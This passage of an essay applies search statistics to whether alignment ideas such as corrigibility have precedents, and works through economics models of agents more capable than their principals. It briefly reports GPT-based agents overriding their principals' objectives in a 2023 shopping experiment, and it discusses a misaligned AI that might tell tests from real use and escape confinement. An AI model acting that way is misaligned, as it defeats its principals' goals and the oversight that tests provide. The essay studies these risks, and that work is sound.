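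Ideas that depend on trained neural networks have had much less time to be discovered more than once. Ogburn noted that nobody could build an aeroplane until there were light, powerful engines. Similarly, nobody could explain how pairs of attention heads in a language model continue a repeated pattern until there were language models with attention heads. The standard design for these models dates from 2017, and Olsson and colleagues published their explanation in 2022, so anyone else had about five years to find it first.

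Duplication also depends on how much interest an idea attracts. Clancy concludes that people often duplicate ideas whose importance is obvious in advance but seldom duplicate others. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that two teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Strong interest can partly offset the short history of ideas about neural networks, because so many people now study the same few designs.

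An idea that seems to belong to an old subject can still have been discovered less often if few people had reason to look for it. Economists have always had reason to ask how to make an employee work harder, but until people began to imagine very capable machines, few economists had reason to want an agent that is indifferent to being switched off and builds successors that are also indifferent. Corrigibility may therefore have fewer precedents than its connection with delegation suggests.

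Separation between fields has mixed effects on how often ideas are rediscovered. Communities that don't read each other's work may be less likely to have the same ideas, because they stop asking the same questions. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects grew less similar each year.

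When they do ask the same question, however, neither side learns that the other has answered it. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could help with. Around the end of the Cold War, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. Similarly, whenever alignment researchers and economists both study delegation, the alignment researchers don't learn of the older work in time to avoid repeating it.

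Finally, the rate depends on how generally the author states the idea. An author could describe a mesa-optimizer by writing that "choosing decision-makers by their results can favour those with aims of their own", which could have occurred to anyone who has hired staff or voted. The idea is much less likely to have a precedent when stated as "training a neural network by gradient descent can produce a network that runs its own search for ways to reach a different objective", because only people who knew about such training could have thought of it.

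### Ranges for two kinds of idea

The following ranges are judgements for a full match in published academic work, before any search. They use the formula for someone who has the idea today.

For a general idea about delegation, incentives or rational choice, a defensible range is 40 to 80%. The range comes from assuming that people could have had the idea at any time in the past 50 years and that the chance of somebody publishing it was 1 to 3% a year, so *m* is between 0.5 and 1.5. One such general idea is that a disloyal agent will behave well until it has enough trust to do serious damage, which Sobel seems to have modelled in 1985. The top of the range suits ideas that can be stated in a sentence without mentioning machines. An idea with four or five necessary elements belongs near the bottom, because an earlier author is less likely to have had them all.

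For an idea that depends on how trained networks work, a defensible range is 5 to 25%. It assumes that somebody else could have had the idea during a period of about five years, at a rate of 1 to 6% a year, so *m* is between 0.05 and 0.3. The higher annual rate allows for how many people now work on these systems. The range applies only to ideas that really need these networks. Polysemanticity, which Olah and colleagues named in 2020, does not qualify, because neurons that mix several features are possible in much older networks and researchers had been writing about them since at least 2012.

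## How much an empty search proves

Two probabilities determine how far an empty search lowers the chance that an idea has a precedent. The first, *p*, is the probability, judged before the search, that a precedent exists. The previous section gave ranges for it. The second, the detection probability *r*, is the chance that the search finds and recognises at least one precedent if any exists.

### The updating formula

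Suppose 700 of 1,000 ideas have a precedent, so *p* is 0.7. If researchers search for a precedent for each idea with an *r* of 0.2, they find 140 precedents and miss 560. They also find nothing for the 300 ideas without a precedent, which makes 860 empty searches. A precedent exists in 560 of those cases, or 65%. With an *r* of 0.9, the researchers would miss only 70 precedents, so a precedent would exist in 70 of 370 empty searches, or 19%.

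In general, the probability that a precedent exists after an empty search is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

The numerator is the chance that a precedent exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the chance that the search finds nothing, whether or not a precedent exists. Equivalently, an empty search multiplies the odds of a precedent by 1 − *r*. At *p* = 0.7 the odds are 7 to 3, and an empty search with an *r* of 0.9 cuts them to 0.7 to 3.

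The formula assumes that nobody mistakes an unrelated work for a precedent, which is reasonable if someone checks every candidate against the element chart. Vets make a similar assumption when they try to show that a country is free of a cattle disease, because they investigate each positive test, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*.

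A searcher can also turn the formula around and ask how good the search must be. To bring the probability of a precedent down to 5%, *r* must be

(*p* − 0.05) / 0.95*p*

For an empty search to make someone 95% sure that no precedent exists, its probability of detecting one must be about 0.98 if the prior probability of a precedent (*p*) is 0.7, 0.92 if *p* is 0.4 and 0.53 if *p* is 0.1. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reach the last figure in *Invasive species eradication* for managers who are already 90% sure they have removed a pest and want to be 95% sure. To be 99% sure, the managers would need a detection probability of 0.91.

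Ramsey and colleagues also warn that the chance of at least one error grows as such conclusions accumulate. If managers declare ten zones free of a pest, each with 95% confidence, there is a 40% chance that at least one declaration is wrong. The same applies to a glossary that marks ten alignment ideas as unprecedented, each with 95% confidence, if the errors are independent.

### Why a single precedent is the hard case

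Detection probability is different from recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. One document is enough to refute a no-precedent claim, so a search with poor recall can still be very likely to succeed if many documents contain the idea. If there are *m* such documents, and the search finds each with probability *q*, independently of the others, the earlier formula for synonyms applies:

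*r* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

If *q* is 0.2, roughly the recall that the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study achieved, *r* is 0.89 for ten documents, 0.49 for three and 0.2 for one.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, simulated searches for prior art, which is earlier work that can defeat a patent application. They used 500 patents that had prior art in the collection and 500 that did not. Reading the first 100 results found about 55% of the relevant documents on average, but led to the right decision for 95.8% of the 1,000 patents. If all 42 errors were missed prior art, the search detected prior art for about 92% of the patents that had any. A search for precedents would probably do worse, because the study's collection included only documents relevant to at least one patent in the test set.

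An empty search is therefore better evidence that no body of research exists than that no single article does. If economists had written 20 articles on a question, a search with a *q* of 0.2 would find at least one of them 99% of the time, unless they all used words the searcher failed to guess. Ecologists confirming that a pest is gone have to decide how many survivors they are looking for. Ramsey and colleagues generally assume that only one small area is still occupied, which is the hardest case to detect. Someone who claims that no earlier work contains an idea should likewise assume that only one precedent exists.

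It may also be common for an idea to have only one precedent. Under the Poisson model from the previous section, if ideas of some kind have had an average of 1.2 discoverers, 70% have had at least one, and just over half of those have had exactly one. If each discoverer wrote one document and *q* is 0.2, *r* averages only 0.31 over the ideas that have a precedent.

The reader also has to recognise the idea. If a search returns the right document 80% of the time, and the reader recognises the idea in 70% of those cases, *r* is 0.56. *Modular literature review* describes 29 extra searches that checked a finished review of health research and found four records the review would probably have missed otherwise. The reviewers had mistakenly rejected one after reading its title and abstract. Another reported the relevant outcomes only in the full article. Precedents are probably harder to recognise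 than medical studies, because their abstracts may describe a problem that seems unrelated to AI.

### Why repeating a search adds little

If two searches would fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. Two such searches, each with an *r* of 0.72, would both miss about 8% of the time (0.28 × 0.28), so their combined *r* is 0.92. If the same causes would make both fail, their combined *r* stays at 0.72.

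These figures come from the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. The aircraft carried two recorders, each with a beacon that emits sound underwater. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash and that a ship passing close enough had a 90% chance of detecting a working one, so the chance of detecting any given beacon was 0.72. For the chance of detecting at least one, they took a weighted average of the case where the beacons survive or fail independently and the case where they survive or fail together, which gave 0.77. Ships had covered the area where the wreck lay and heard nothing. A later search found the wreck there in April 2011, and tests on a recovered beacon suggested that both beacons had failed.

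The usual shared cause of failure in literature searches is vocabulary. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the searcher's terms match those of the precedent, and that a database search with matching terms succeeds 80% of the time. One search then has an *r* of 0.4. Searching three databases would raise this to 0.78 if the searches were independent. But they all use the same terms, so the true figure is just under 0.5, and adding more databases cannot raise it above 0.5. At *p* = 0.7, three empty searches leave a 54% chance of a precedent, compared with 34% if they were independent. Searching in another discipline's terms or asking a specialist helps more than searching another database, because either can succeed when the original terms are wrong.

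Stone and colleagues dealt with overconfidence in two ways that also suit literature searches. They capped the detection probability of their sensors at 0.9, because estimates from manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic. Aircraft and ships had also looked for floating debris for almost six days without finding any, which seemed unlikely if the search had worked as assumed, so the team assigned a 70% chance that it had been ineffective for unknown reasons. Similarly, if there is a 30% chance that a searcher has misunderstood where an idea would appear, a method's *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.63.

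### Testing a search on known precedents

The most direct way to estimate *r* is to try the whole search procedure on ideas with known precedents, as suggested earlier for keyword searching. Reviewers occasionally run a similar test with documents. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) advises them to collect a benchmark set of relevant studies before designing a search, preferably from sources other than the databases they will use, and then count how many the search retrieves. Lagisz and colleagues found that only one of 100 sampled systematic reviews and one of 100 sampled protocols for medical reviews mentioned the practice.

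For a no-precedent claim, the test should count ideas instead of documents. One person chooses, say, 15 ideas that have a known full match in older work. Another person, who doesn't know the matches, searches for each using the methods and time limit of the real search. An idea counts as recovered only if the searcher finds a full match and grades it correctly, so the test covers recognition as well as retrieval. Few alignment ideas have a confirmed full match, so some of the 15 would have to come from other fields, as Tai's model does.

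The searcher also has to ignore any work that already compares the alignment idea with its precedent. Otherwise, they could find Holmstrom and Milgrom's article through Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. That shortcut doesn't exist when nobody has noticed the match. This rule is hard to enforce with a language model, which may have learned of the match in training.

Suppose the searcher recovers 12 of the 15 ideas. The best estimate of *r* is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.93. At *p* = 0.7, the probability of a precedent after an empty search could be anywhere from 14% to 51%. Even if the searcher recovered all 15, the interval would start at about 0.8. The searcher would have to recover more than 160 ideas without a miss to show by this method that *r* is at least 0.98. Lagisz and colleagues report that developers of medical search filters have used benchmark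 sets of 15 to 1,347 studies, and that nobody has established the best size.

The earlier warning that known cases make a method look better than it is also applies here, and the bias can be large. Suppose that half of all precedents are easy to find, with an *r* of 0.9, and half are hard, with an *r* of 0.2, so the true average is 0.55. If earlier researchers noticed precedents at the same rates, about 82% of known cases are easy ones, and testing a search on the known cases would give an average of 0.77. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* describes the same bias in tests on documents, where measured recall may be too high if the searches used to build the benchmark set missed some studies.

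Average recall can also mislead about an individual search. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that searching Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar had an overall recall of 96% across many medical reviews. But for any one review, this combination had a 33% chance of missing more than 5% of the relevant references. A searcher who recovers most ideas about incentives may do badly on one about constitutional law, so the test ideas should resemble the one in question.

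### Why capture-recapture fails when nothing turns up

Capture-recapture estimates how many documents a search missed, and it doesn't need a benchmark set. Two people search independently and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 20 relevant papers and the other finds 15, including 10 of those 20. The second person found half of the first person's papers, so the second list probably contains about half of all the relevant papers, which makes the total about 30. Together they found 25, so about five are missing.

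*Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections*, a Belgian study, uses a version called Chapman's formula. If the two people find *a* and *b* papers, and *c* papers are on both lists, the estimated total is

(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*c* + 1) − 1

This gives 29.5 in the example. If neither person finds anything, it gives 1 × 1 / 1 − 1 = 0 however carefully they searched, so the zero is no evidence that no precedent exists. The simpler calculation gives no answer in this case, because it requires dividing zero by zero.

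The method has problems even when both people find something. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two medical reviews for which researchers used different statistical models to estimate how many articles were missing. The estimates were 82 and 127 for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other. People who use the same search terms also tend to find the same papers, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

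Searchers can still use capture-recapture as a warning by applying it to partial matches. If two people each find ten partial matches and only two are on both lists, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of about 21 more that neither person found. A full match could easily be among them, so the search should continue. A large overlap is less informative, because both people may have missed the same discipline.

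### When to stop reading

Software for systematic reviews can rank search results by predicted relevance and update the ranking as the reviewer accepts or rejects papers. The reviewer can then stop before the end of the list, but needs a rule for when to stop. Many reviewers stop after a long run of irrelevant papers.

Recent tests show that this rule is unsafe. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tried 15 stopping methods on 81 collections of papers that reviewers had already read in full. Stopping after a run of irrelevant papers found only about 35% of the relevant ones on average across the settings tested. Such a run often ended when the software reached a new cluster of relevant papers. A literature that describes an idea in unfamiliar words could well form such a cluster.

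Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, ran 35,000 simulations on five collections of papers. On average, a reviewer had to read 2.9% of one collection to find every relevant paper, but 76.9% of another. No stopping rule they tested worked reliably on all five. They also describe a real review whose team stopped after 100 irrelevant papers in a row, having read about 2,900 of 35,353. The team later found more relevant papers among those it had skipped.

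CMH was the only method in Repke and colleagues' test that never stopped before reaching its recall target. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen introduced it in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*. It calculates how likely the results so far would be if the reviewer had missed the target, and stops when that likelihood is low enough. It often continues well past the best stopping point. Müller-Hansen also co-authored Repke's test, so the test wasn't fully independent, but others can check it using the team's published code and simulation data.

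These results apply only loosely to searches for precedents. Repke and colleagues left out collections in which fewer than 1% of the papers were relevant, while a search for precedents may have one relevant paper among thousands. Rules with a recall target also don't suit an empty search, because the searcher has no relevant papers from which to estimate recall. The searcher could train ranking software on partial matches instead, but the software might then rank a full match from another discipline near the bottom.

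Reading all of a moderately long list is safer than stopping early. *Searching for studies*, a guide for social science reviewers, estimates that people can scan 120 abstracts an hour, so 2,000 would take about 17 hours. If the only precedent is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, someone who stops halfway has a 50% chance of missing it.

Fletcher and Stevenson propose that a searcher continue as long as the chance that the next document is relevant, multiplied by the value of settling the question, outweighs the effort of reading it. In one version of their patent test, searches using this rule and its variants stopped after about 3 to 19 documents on average and gave the right decision for 83 to 95% of patents. Two older methods required reading about 1,600 and 2,100 documents and were right at least 99% of the time. Stopping early was worthwhile because Fletcher and Stevenson gave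 fairly high weight to the effort of reading each document. A false no-precedent claim can mislead readers for years, while scanning an abstract takes half a minute, so the same rule would favour a much longer search.

The two researchers also tested a rule for medical reviews in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026). Under this rule, a reviewer stops once the studies found so far clearly place a diagnostic test's accuracy above or below a threshold. For 93 to 97% of the questions, the conclusion matched the one from all the evidence, even though the reviewer had found only 31 to 42% of the relevant studies. This works because each new study usually changes the estimate only slightly. The same shortcut doesn't work for a no-precedent claim, because a single unread paper can refute it.

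When the remaining papers in a list are unlikely to be relevant, the searcher has reason to leave the list but not to end the search. Searching with another discipline's terms for the next hour may be more useful. Reviewers often don't report their stopping rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found that, of 96 reviews that used software to automatically exclude papers, 57 did not give one.

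### If the inputs are guesses

The ranges for *p* are judgements, and even a careful test gives only a rough value for *r*, so the formula's answer can look more precise than it is. Stone and colleagues also relied on subjective estimates, and searchers who used their analysis found the wreck within a week, but one success doesn't show that such estimates are generally reliable. It is better to vary the estimates and see which conclusions change.

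The table gives the probability that a precedent exists after an empty search. The values of *p* are the ends of the previous section's ranges.

| Kind of idea | *p* | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation, incentives or rational choice | 0.8 | 76% | 67% | 44% | 29% |
| Delegation, incentives or rational choice | 0.4 | 35% | 25% | 12% | 6% |
| Dependent on trained networks | 0.25 | 21% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
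| Dependent on trained networks | 0.05 | 4% | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |

For a general idea about delegation, incentives or rational choice, none of these searches justifies 95% confidence that no precedent exists. If *r* is 0.5 or less, the chance of a precedent is still at least 25%. If *r* is 0.8 or more, the idea is more likely than not to be new. These conclusions hold across the whole range of *p*.

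An idea that depends on trained networks is unlikely to have a precedent even after a poor search, mainly because it was unlikely to have one to begin with. An empty search with an *r* of 0.2 lowers the probability only from 25% to 21%, so whoever ran it shouldn't present it as strong evidence.

Other conclusions depend on the guesses. After an empty search with an *r* of 0.5, the chance that a general idea has a precedent could be anywhere from 25% to 67%, so the formula doesn't show whether the idea is probably new. An idea about trained networks is 95% likely to be new before any search if *p* is 0.05, but if *p* is 0.25, reaching 95% takes an empty search with an *r* of about 0.84.

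People who disagree about *p* can still agree on how much an empty search should change their minds. If *r* is 0.8, an empty search cuts the odds of a precedent to a fifth, whatever *p* is. A searcher can therefore report a range for *r*, explain how they estimated it, and let readers apply it to their own *p*.

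## A worked case: has economics studied agents more capable than their principals?

In 2019 and 2020, the economist Robin Hanson and several alignment researchers disagreed about whether economists had studied agents who are smarter than the people they work for. Both sides made claims about what a very large literature contains, but neither described a full search of it. Much of the relevant work also uses different terms, so the dispute is a good case for trying the methods described so far.

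In a principal-agent problem, such as the gold mine owner's, the principal cannot fully observe the work or knowledge of an agent with different interests. Suppose effort costs a worker $10 and raises a project's chance of success from 50% to 75%. An employer who sees only the result and cannot fine the worker for failure has to offer a $40 bonus for success, so that the extra 25 percentage points are worth $10 to the worker. The worker then receives $30 on average for $10 of effort. Economists call the extra $20 an agency rent.

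### Hanson's claim

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, some come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, took this to mean that smarter agents would extract so much from their principals that people would end up worse off. He replied that economists had found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions and noisy results, but had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. He repeated the point in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

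Hanson also mentioned that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent". That figure shows how much economists have written about agents, but not whether any of it concerns principals less capable than their agents.

Christiano answered that the same models assume a perfectly rational principal. He thought most economists would treat greater intelligence as having more information, and expected a less rational principal to suffer the same kind of losses as a less informed one. Hanson replied that only certain information causes trouble, such as what an agent knows about its own ability and effort, and that smarter agents don't necessarily have more of it. He added that economists had some models of less rational principals with perfectly rational agents, which did not show "huge added agency rents".

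A reader searched Google Scholar and the five review papers cited in Hanson's post, found no such models, and asked him which ones he meant. Hanson sent a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent", then another that added "bounded rationality", along with three papers. The reader said all three were about agents less rational than their principals, or about agents and principals with equal limits.

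A single reference would have shown that such models exist. Hanson's failure to give one is weak evidence that they don't, since people often remember a result without remembering where they read it. The reader's search found nothing, but this is also weak evidence because the search relied on the same few terms.

### Two papers after "extensive searching"

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson looked into the question more thoroughly in their February 2020 review, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* Despite "extensive searching" and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent.

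They had a good explanation for this. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that most economic questions about limited rationality are naturally questions about a limited agent. A review of behavioural contract theory likewise reported that in almost all applications the agent is psychologically limited and the principal is fully rational. If few economists had a reason to build models in which the principal is more limited than the agent, the absence of such models is easier to believe.

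They also looked for principals who are unaware of something the agent can do. Another economist, Daniel Garrett, gave them the example of a principal who rewards an agent for cutting carbon dioxide and thinks capturing the gas is the only way to do it. If a chemical reaction would also cut carbon dioxide but kill everyone, the principal may be paying the agent to cause it. Garrett suggested that economists give such cases little attention because the conclusion is so immediate.

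Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature was little evidence for or against either Christiano's scenario or the older one in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than people. They gave several other reasons:

- Results in agency theory depend heavily on each model's assumptions, so they may not carry over to AI.
- Most models assume that courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong had already objected, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, that Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals that can restrain the agent.
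- Agency rents leave out what an agent does with its gains. If an agent buys a gun with its wages and later shoots the principal, the rent does not include the harm.

Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually large rents. AI systems could become rich and influential by earning ordinary ones.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents, and had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is a special case. In response to the complaints that models are "brittle" and "limited," he said people could say the same of any theory. In a reply collected in *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, he argued that if unawareness explained a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had plenty of reason to model it. He also pointed out that supply and demand is a useful model even though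 its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. Carlier answered that the economists they had consulted expected to learn little from models of unawareness, and that others might have disagreed.

A model in which both parties are perfectly rational cannot show what happens when the principal is not. This missing feature is a more specific problem than brittleness, which Hanson was right to call a generic complaint. His argument from silence also assumes that economists fill most useful gaps, but Yamashita's remark suggests that they had not been asking this question.

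The moderator who selected the post for the forum's curated list praised it but was concerned that many of its conclusions depended on negative results and that, apart from mentioning the economists, it did not describe the search. The moderator wanted a description like those in systematic reviews, so that readers could repeat the search and notice what it might have missed.

Carlier had recorded some of this in an earlier comment, which appears in *All of apc's Comments + Replies* ("apc" is Carlier's username). The comment lists several near misses, as a search log should, including a paper on delegation to an agent who knows of more options than the principal. Carlier added that the literature review was probably not "totally thorough".

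### What "more capable" could mean

The participants moved between "smarter", "more rational" and "more capable", which can refer to different things. An element chart for the disputed idea needs to separate them. Besides having interests of its own, the agent would have four properties:

1. It knows more. It has facts that the principal lacks, though the principal could use them equally well if someone supplied them.
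2. It reasons better. Given the same facts, it reaches conclusions that the principal would miss, as a strong chess player does when both players can see the whole board.
3. It can do things that the principal cannot foresee.
4. Its better reasoning is what reveals those actions, so a wider gap in reasoning produces more of them.

The last element comes from Carlier and Davidson's description of the danger, in which an AI agent thinks of new and unanticipated actions as it becomes more intelligent. Without this element, an agent could be a brilliant reasoner and have an unexpected option that is unrelated to its reasoning.

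The search is also harder because "principal" in contract theory usually means the party that designs the contract. When a company writes contracts that exploit its customers' mistakes, economists call the company the principal and the customer the agent, even though the customer is paying for a service. Carlier and Davidson mention this research as a case where the principal is the more capable party. Other economists avoid both words and write about experts and consumers, or advisers and clients. A search for "boundedly rational principal" would miss most of this work.

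### Experts, agencies and professionals

A credence good is a service whose buyer cannot judge what they need, such as a car repair or medical treatment. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models an expert who sees whether a customer's problem is major or minor and recommends a treatment at a price posted in advance. The customer may pay to check the recommendation before accepting it.

Suppose that a major problem, which occurs 40% of the time, is worth $100 to fix, and a minor one is worth $20. A customer who knows only the average value, $52, won't pay enough to cover a major treatment that costs the expert $60, so the expert has to earn some trust. Kim finds that customers gain nothing if checking the expert is free, because the expert can then charge the full value of each repair. They also gain nothing if checking is prohibitively expensive. They gain when checking has a moderate cost,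 because the expert has to cut the price to make checking worthwhile. The expert must also cheat occasionally, since nobody would pay to check an expert who was always honest.

The expert in this model knows more than the customer but does not reason better. The customer draws every correct conclusion from the available evidence and knows all of the expert's options. Kim's paper is recent, but research on credence goods goes back to a 1973 article by Darby and Karni.

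Research on delegation to better-informed officials is similar. In a standard version of a model by Bengt Holmström, a legislature can delegate a policy choice to an agency. The best policy is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the agency knows it, and the agency always wants a policy 0.1 higher. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the best one. If the legislature decided alone, it would choose 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average. Letting the agency choose any policy reduces the loss to 0.01, and forbidding policies above 0.9 reduces it to about 0.0087. In this model, the agency's greater expertise helps the legislature, as Hanson would expect. But the legislature can foresee every possible policy and enforce its limit. Carlier and Davidson compare such limits to confining an AI system, and point out that in these models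 the confinement works by assumption.

Anurag Sharma's 1997 article "Professional as Agent" comes closer. Sharma argued that agency theory had mostly considered owners who know what a manager's job involves but cannot watch it being done. A lay client could watch a surgeon all day without knowing whether each step was right. Sharma called this knowledge asymmetry. It covers trained judgement as well as facts, and the client cannot list everything the professional might do. Sharma also described several restraints on professionals, including their own ethics and supervision by their peers. However, the article is a verbal theory from management research. It is mainly about established professions, where peers can recognise misconduct, and an agent that outreasons everyone has no such peers.

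### Principals who reason less well

Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani published a model of financial advice in 2012 that has the feature Hanson's questioner was looking for. In the model, companies pay advisers a commission for selling their products. "Wary" customers cannot see the commission but work out how it affects the advice, while "naive" customers assume the advice is unbiased.

In a simplified example, a product is worth $1,000 to half of all customers and nothing to the rest, and the adviser recommends it to everyone. A wary customer realises the recommendation carries no information and pays at most $500. A naive customer takes it as proof that the product is suitable and may pay $1,000. Both have the same facts, so the extra $500 is a loss from poor reasoning. Although the adviser is fully rational and the naive customer is not, the paper's terms for them are "adviser" and "customer".

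Computer scientists have studied a much larger gap. In "Rational Proofs" (2012), Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali consider a principal with little computing power who pays an agent with unlimited computing power to answer a question. Suppose the principal wants to know what share of an enormous set of cases satisfies some condition. The agent states a share *q*. The principal picks one case at random, checks it, and pays 1 − (*x* − *q*)², where *x* is 1 if the case satisfies the condition and 0 if not.

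If the true share is 0.3, the agent's expected reward is 0.79 for saying 0.3 and only 0.75 for saying 0.5. The truthful answer always has the highest expected reward, so the principal gets the right answer without being able to calculate it. The result supports Hanson's view that a very smart agent can be manageable, at least when the principal can check a random case and the agent can only answer.

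### Actions the principal has not thought of

Carlier and Davidson describe a model in which an employer does not realise that a worker can improve short-term results at the expense of the company's future. The worker takes advantage of this and the employer loses. The economist who wrote the model gave the worker an action that the employer did not foresee, so the result does not depend on the worker reasoning better than the employer.

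The delegation paper on Carlier's list, by Sarah Auster and Nicola Pavoni, is about an agent who knows of options the principal has never heard of and chooses which to reveal. The agent can gain by keeping quiet about some of them. Carlier considered the paper relevant only if knowing more facts counts as being more capable, which is a reason to have separate columns for knowledge and capability.

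Gabriel Carroll's 2015 article "Robustness and Linear Contracts" studies a principal who knows that the agent may have options the principal is unaware of, and who wants a contract that protects against the worst of them. Suppose the principal knows of only one action, which produces $100 on average and costs the agent $25. If the contract gives the agent half of what it produces, the known action leaves the agent with $25 on average after costs. The agent will switch to an unknown action only if that leaves it at least as well off, so its half must average at least $25. The principal gets the other half, which must also average at least $25, however ingenious the unknown action is.

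This is the best answer in economics to the worry about unforeseen actions. A search for "bounded rationality" would probably miss it, because the principal is fully rational. The guarantee holds only if the principal can measure everything that matters and the worst possible result is zero. Garrett's chemical reaction would violate both conditions, since the principal measures only carbon dioxide and the harm is far worse than producing nothing.

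### Trustees and ministers

Hanson argued that smarter agents need not be worse. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be better off with less capable ones. Lawyers and economists have considered similar cases.

Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of a trustee, or someone in a similar position, to put another person's interests first. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child could not have obtained the lease. The judge feared that if trustees could keep such leases, they would seldom renew one for the people they served. The rule protects a principal who knows less and reasons less well than the trustee, and it covers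 ways of profiting that nobody listed in advance. But it works only if a court can discover the profit and take it away.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a ruler without such a court in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011). A vizier decides whether to betray the dictator to an enemy. In a simplified version, the enemy is strong half the time, a successful betrayal is worth 10 to the vizier, a failed one is worth nothing, and loyalty is worth 6. A vizier who cannot judge the enemy's strength expects 5 from betrayal, so he stays loyal. A competent vizier betrays the dictator whenever the enemy is strong, so weak dictators may prefer mediocre viziers.

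This is a counterexample to Hanson's claim that the literature has not found smarter agents to be more problematic. It also fits Christiano's remark about how economists treat intelligence, because the vizier's competence consists of better information. Carlier and Davidson came close to this work in a footnote prompted by a suggestion from Hanson, where they recommended studying military security because guards have sometimes killed the kings they protected.

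### The chart

In every candidate, the agent has interests of its own, so the chart omits that column.

| Candidate | Knows more | Reasons better | Can act unforeseen | Better reasoning reveals those actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence goods (Kim) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delegation to officials (Holmström) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Professionals (Sharma) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Naive clients (Inderst and Ottaviani) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
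| Rational proofs (Azar and Micali) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Unaware employer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Undisclosed options (Auster and Pavoni) | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Unknown actions (Carroll) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Trustees for children | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Dictators and viziers (Egorov and Sonin) | Yes | No | No | No |

Each partly matches the whole idea. A critic could object that being unaware of an action is a failure of reasoning, which would change the unaware employer's entry in the second column from "No" to "Partly". The last column would stay the same, because the model has no account of how the worker learned of the extra action.

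### Work since 2020

Later research has not clearly filled the gap. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) surveys research on designing incentives, typically performance pay, for workers whose actions a contract cannot specify directly. This is still the problem of hidden effort. Kim's model includes AI, but as a cheap second opinion that helps the customer check the expert.

Other work is about AI agents themselves. In a comment on Hanson's post, one of the researchers behind a 2023 experiment reported that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had overridden their principals' objectives in a simple shopping task. The experiment showed a conflict of interest but did not test whether a wider gap in capability made it worse.

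In "Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation" (2024), Eric Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen model a principal who cannot punish a misaligned AI system or limit its options, but can make tests look the same as real use and prevent the system from remembering earlier tests. With enough tests, the chance of misbehaviour falls towards zero. This result depends on the principal's control of the system's memory, and a much more capable agent might be able to tell the tests apart.

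Kolt (2026), in the Notre Dame Law Review, applies economic agency theory and the common law of agency to AI agents. Rauba and colleagues argue that economists already have the concepts that research on scheming needs. These papers help alignment researchers find the older work, but they are too recent to be precedents for a worry that Hanson and Christiano were discussing in 2019.

### The verdict

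Economists have studied agents who know more than their principals in a large body of research. They have also modeled a rational agent with a less rational principal, and Inderst and Ottaviani's model fully matches that narrower idea. Hanson was therefore right that such models exist, though naive clients can lose a good deal in them. Carlier and Davidson's count of two was too low, but they were probably right that such models are rare in the literature they searched. Economists have also modeled unforeseen actions.

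Formal economics still lacks a model of the link between reasoning and unforeseen actions. None of the models in the chart shows how an agent that reasons better than its principal finds harmful options the principal has not imagined, or how quickly the principal's losses grow as the agent's advantage increases. Hanson and Christiano disagreed about exactly this. Sharma's "Professional as Agent" describes part of the link in words, so it is the closest partial match for the whole idea.

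For the narrower idea of a less rational principal, a reasonable starting probability that a precedent existed was 80%, the top of the range for general ideas about delegation. If the search by Hanson's questioner had a 20% chance of finding an existing model, the updating formula gives a probability of 76% after the search found nothing. Inderst and Ottaviani's paper, published seven years before the exchange, shows that such a model already existed.

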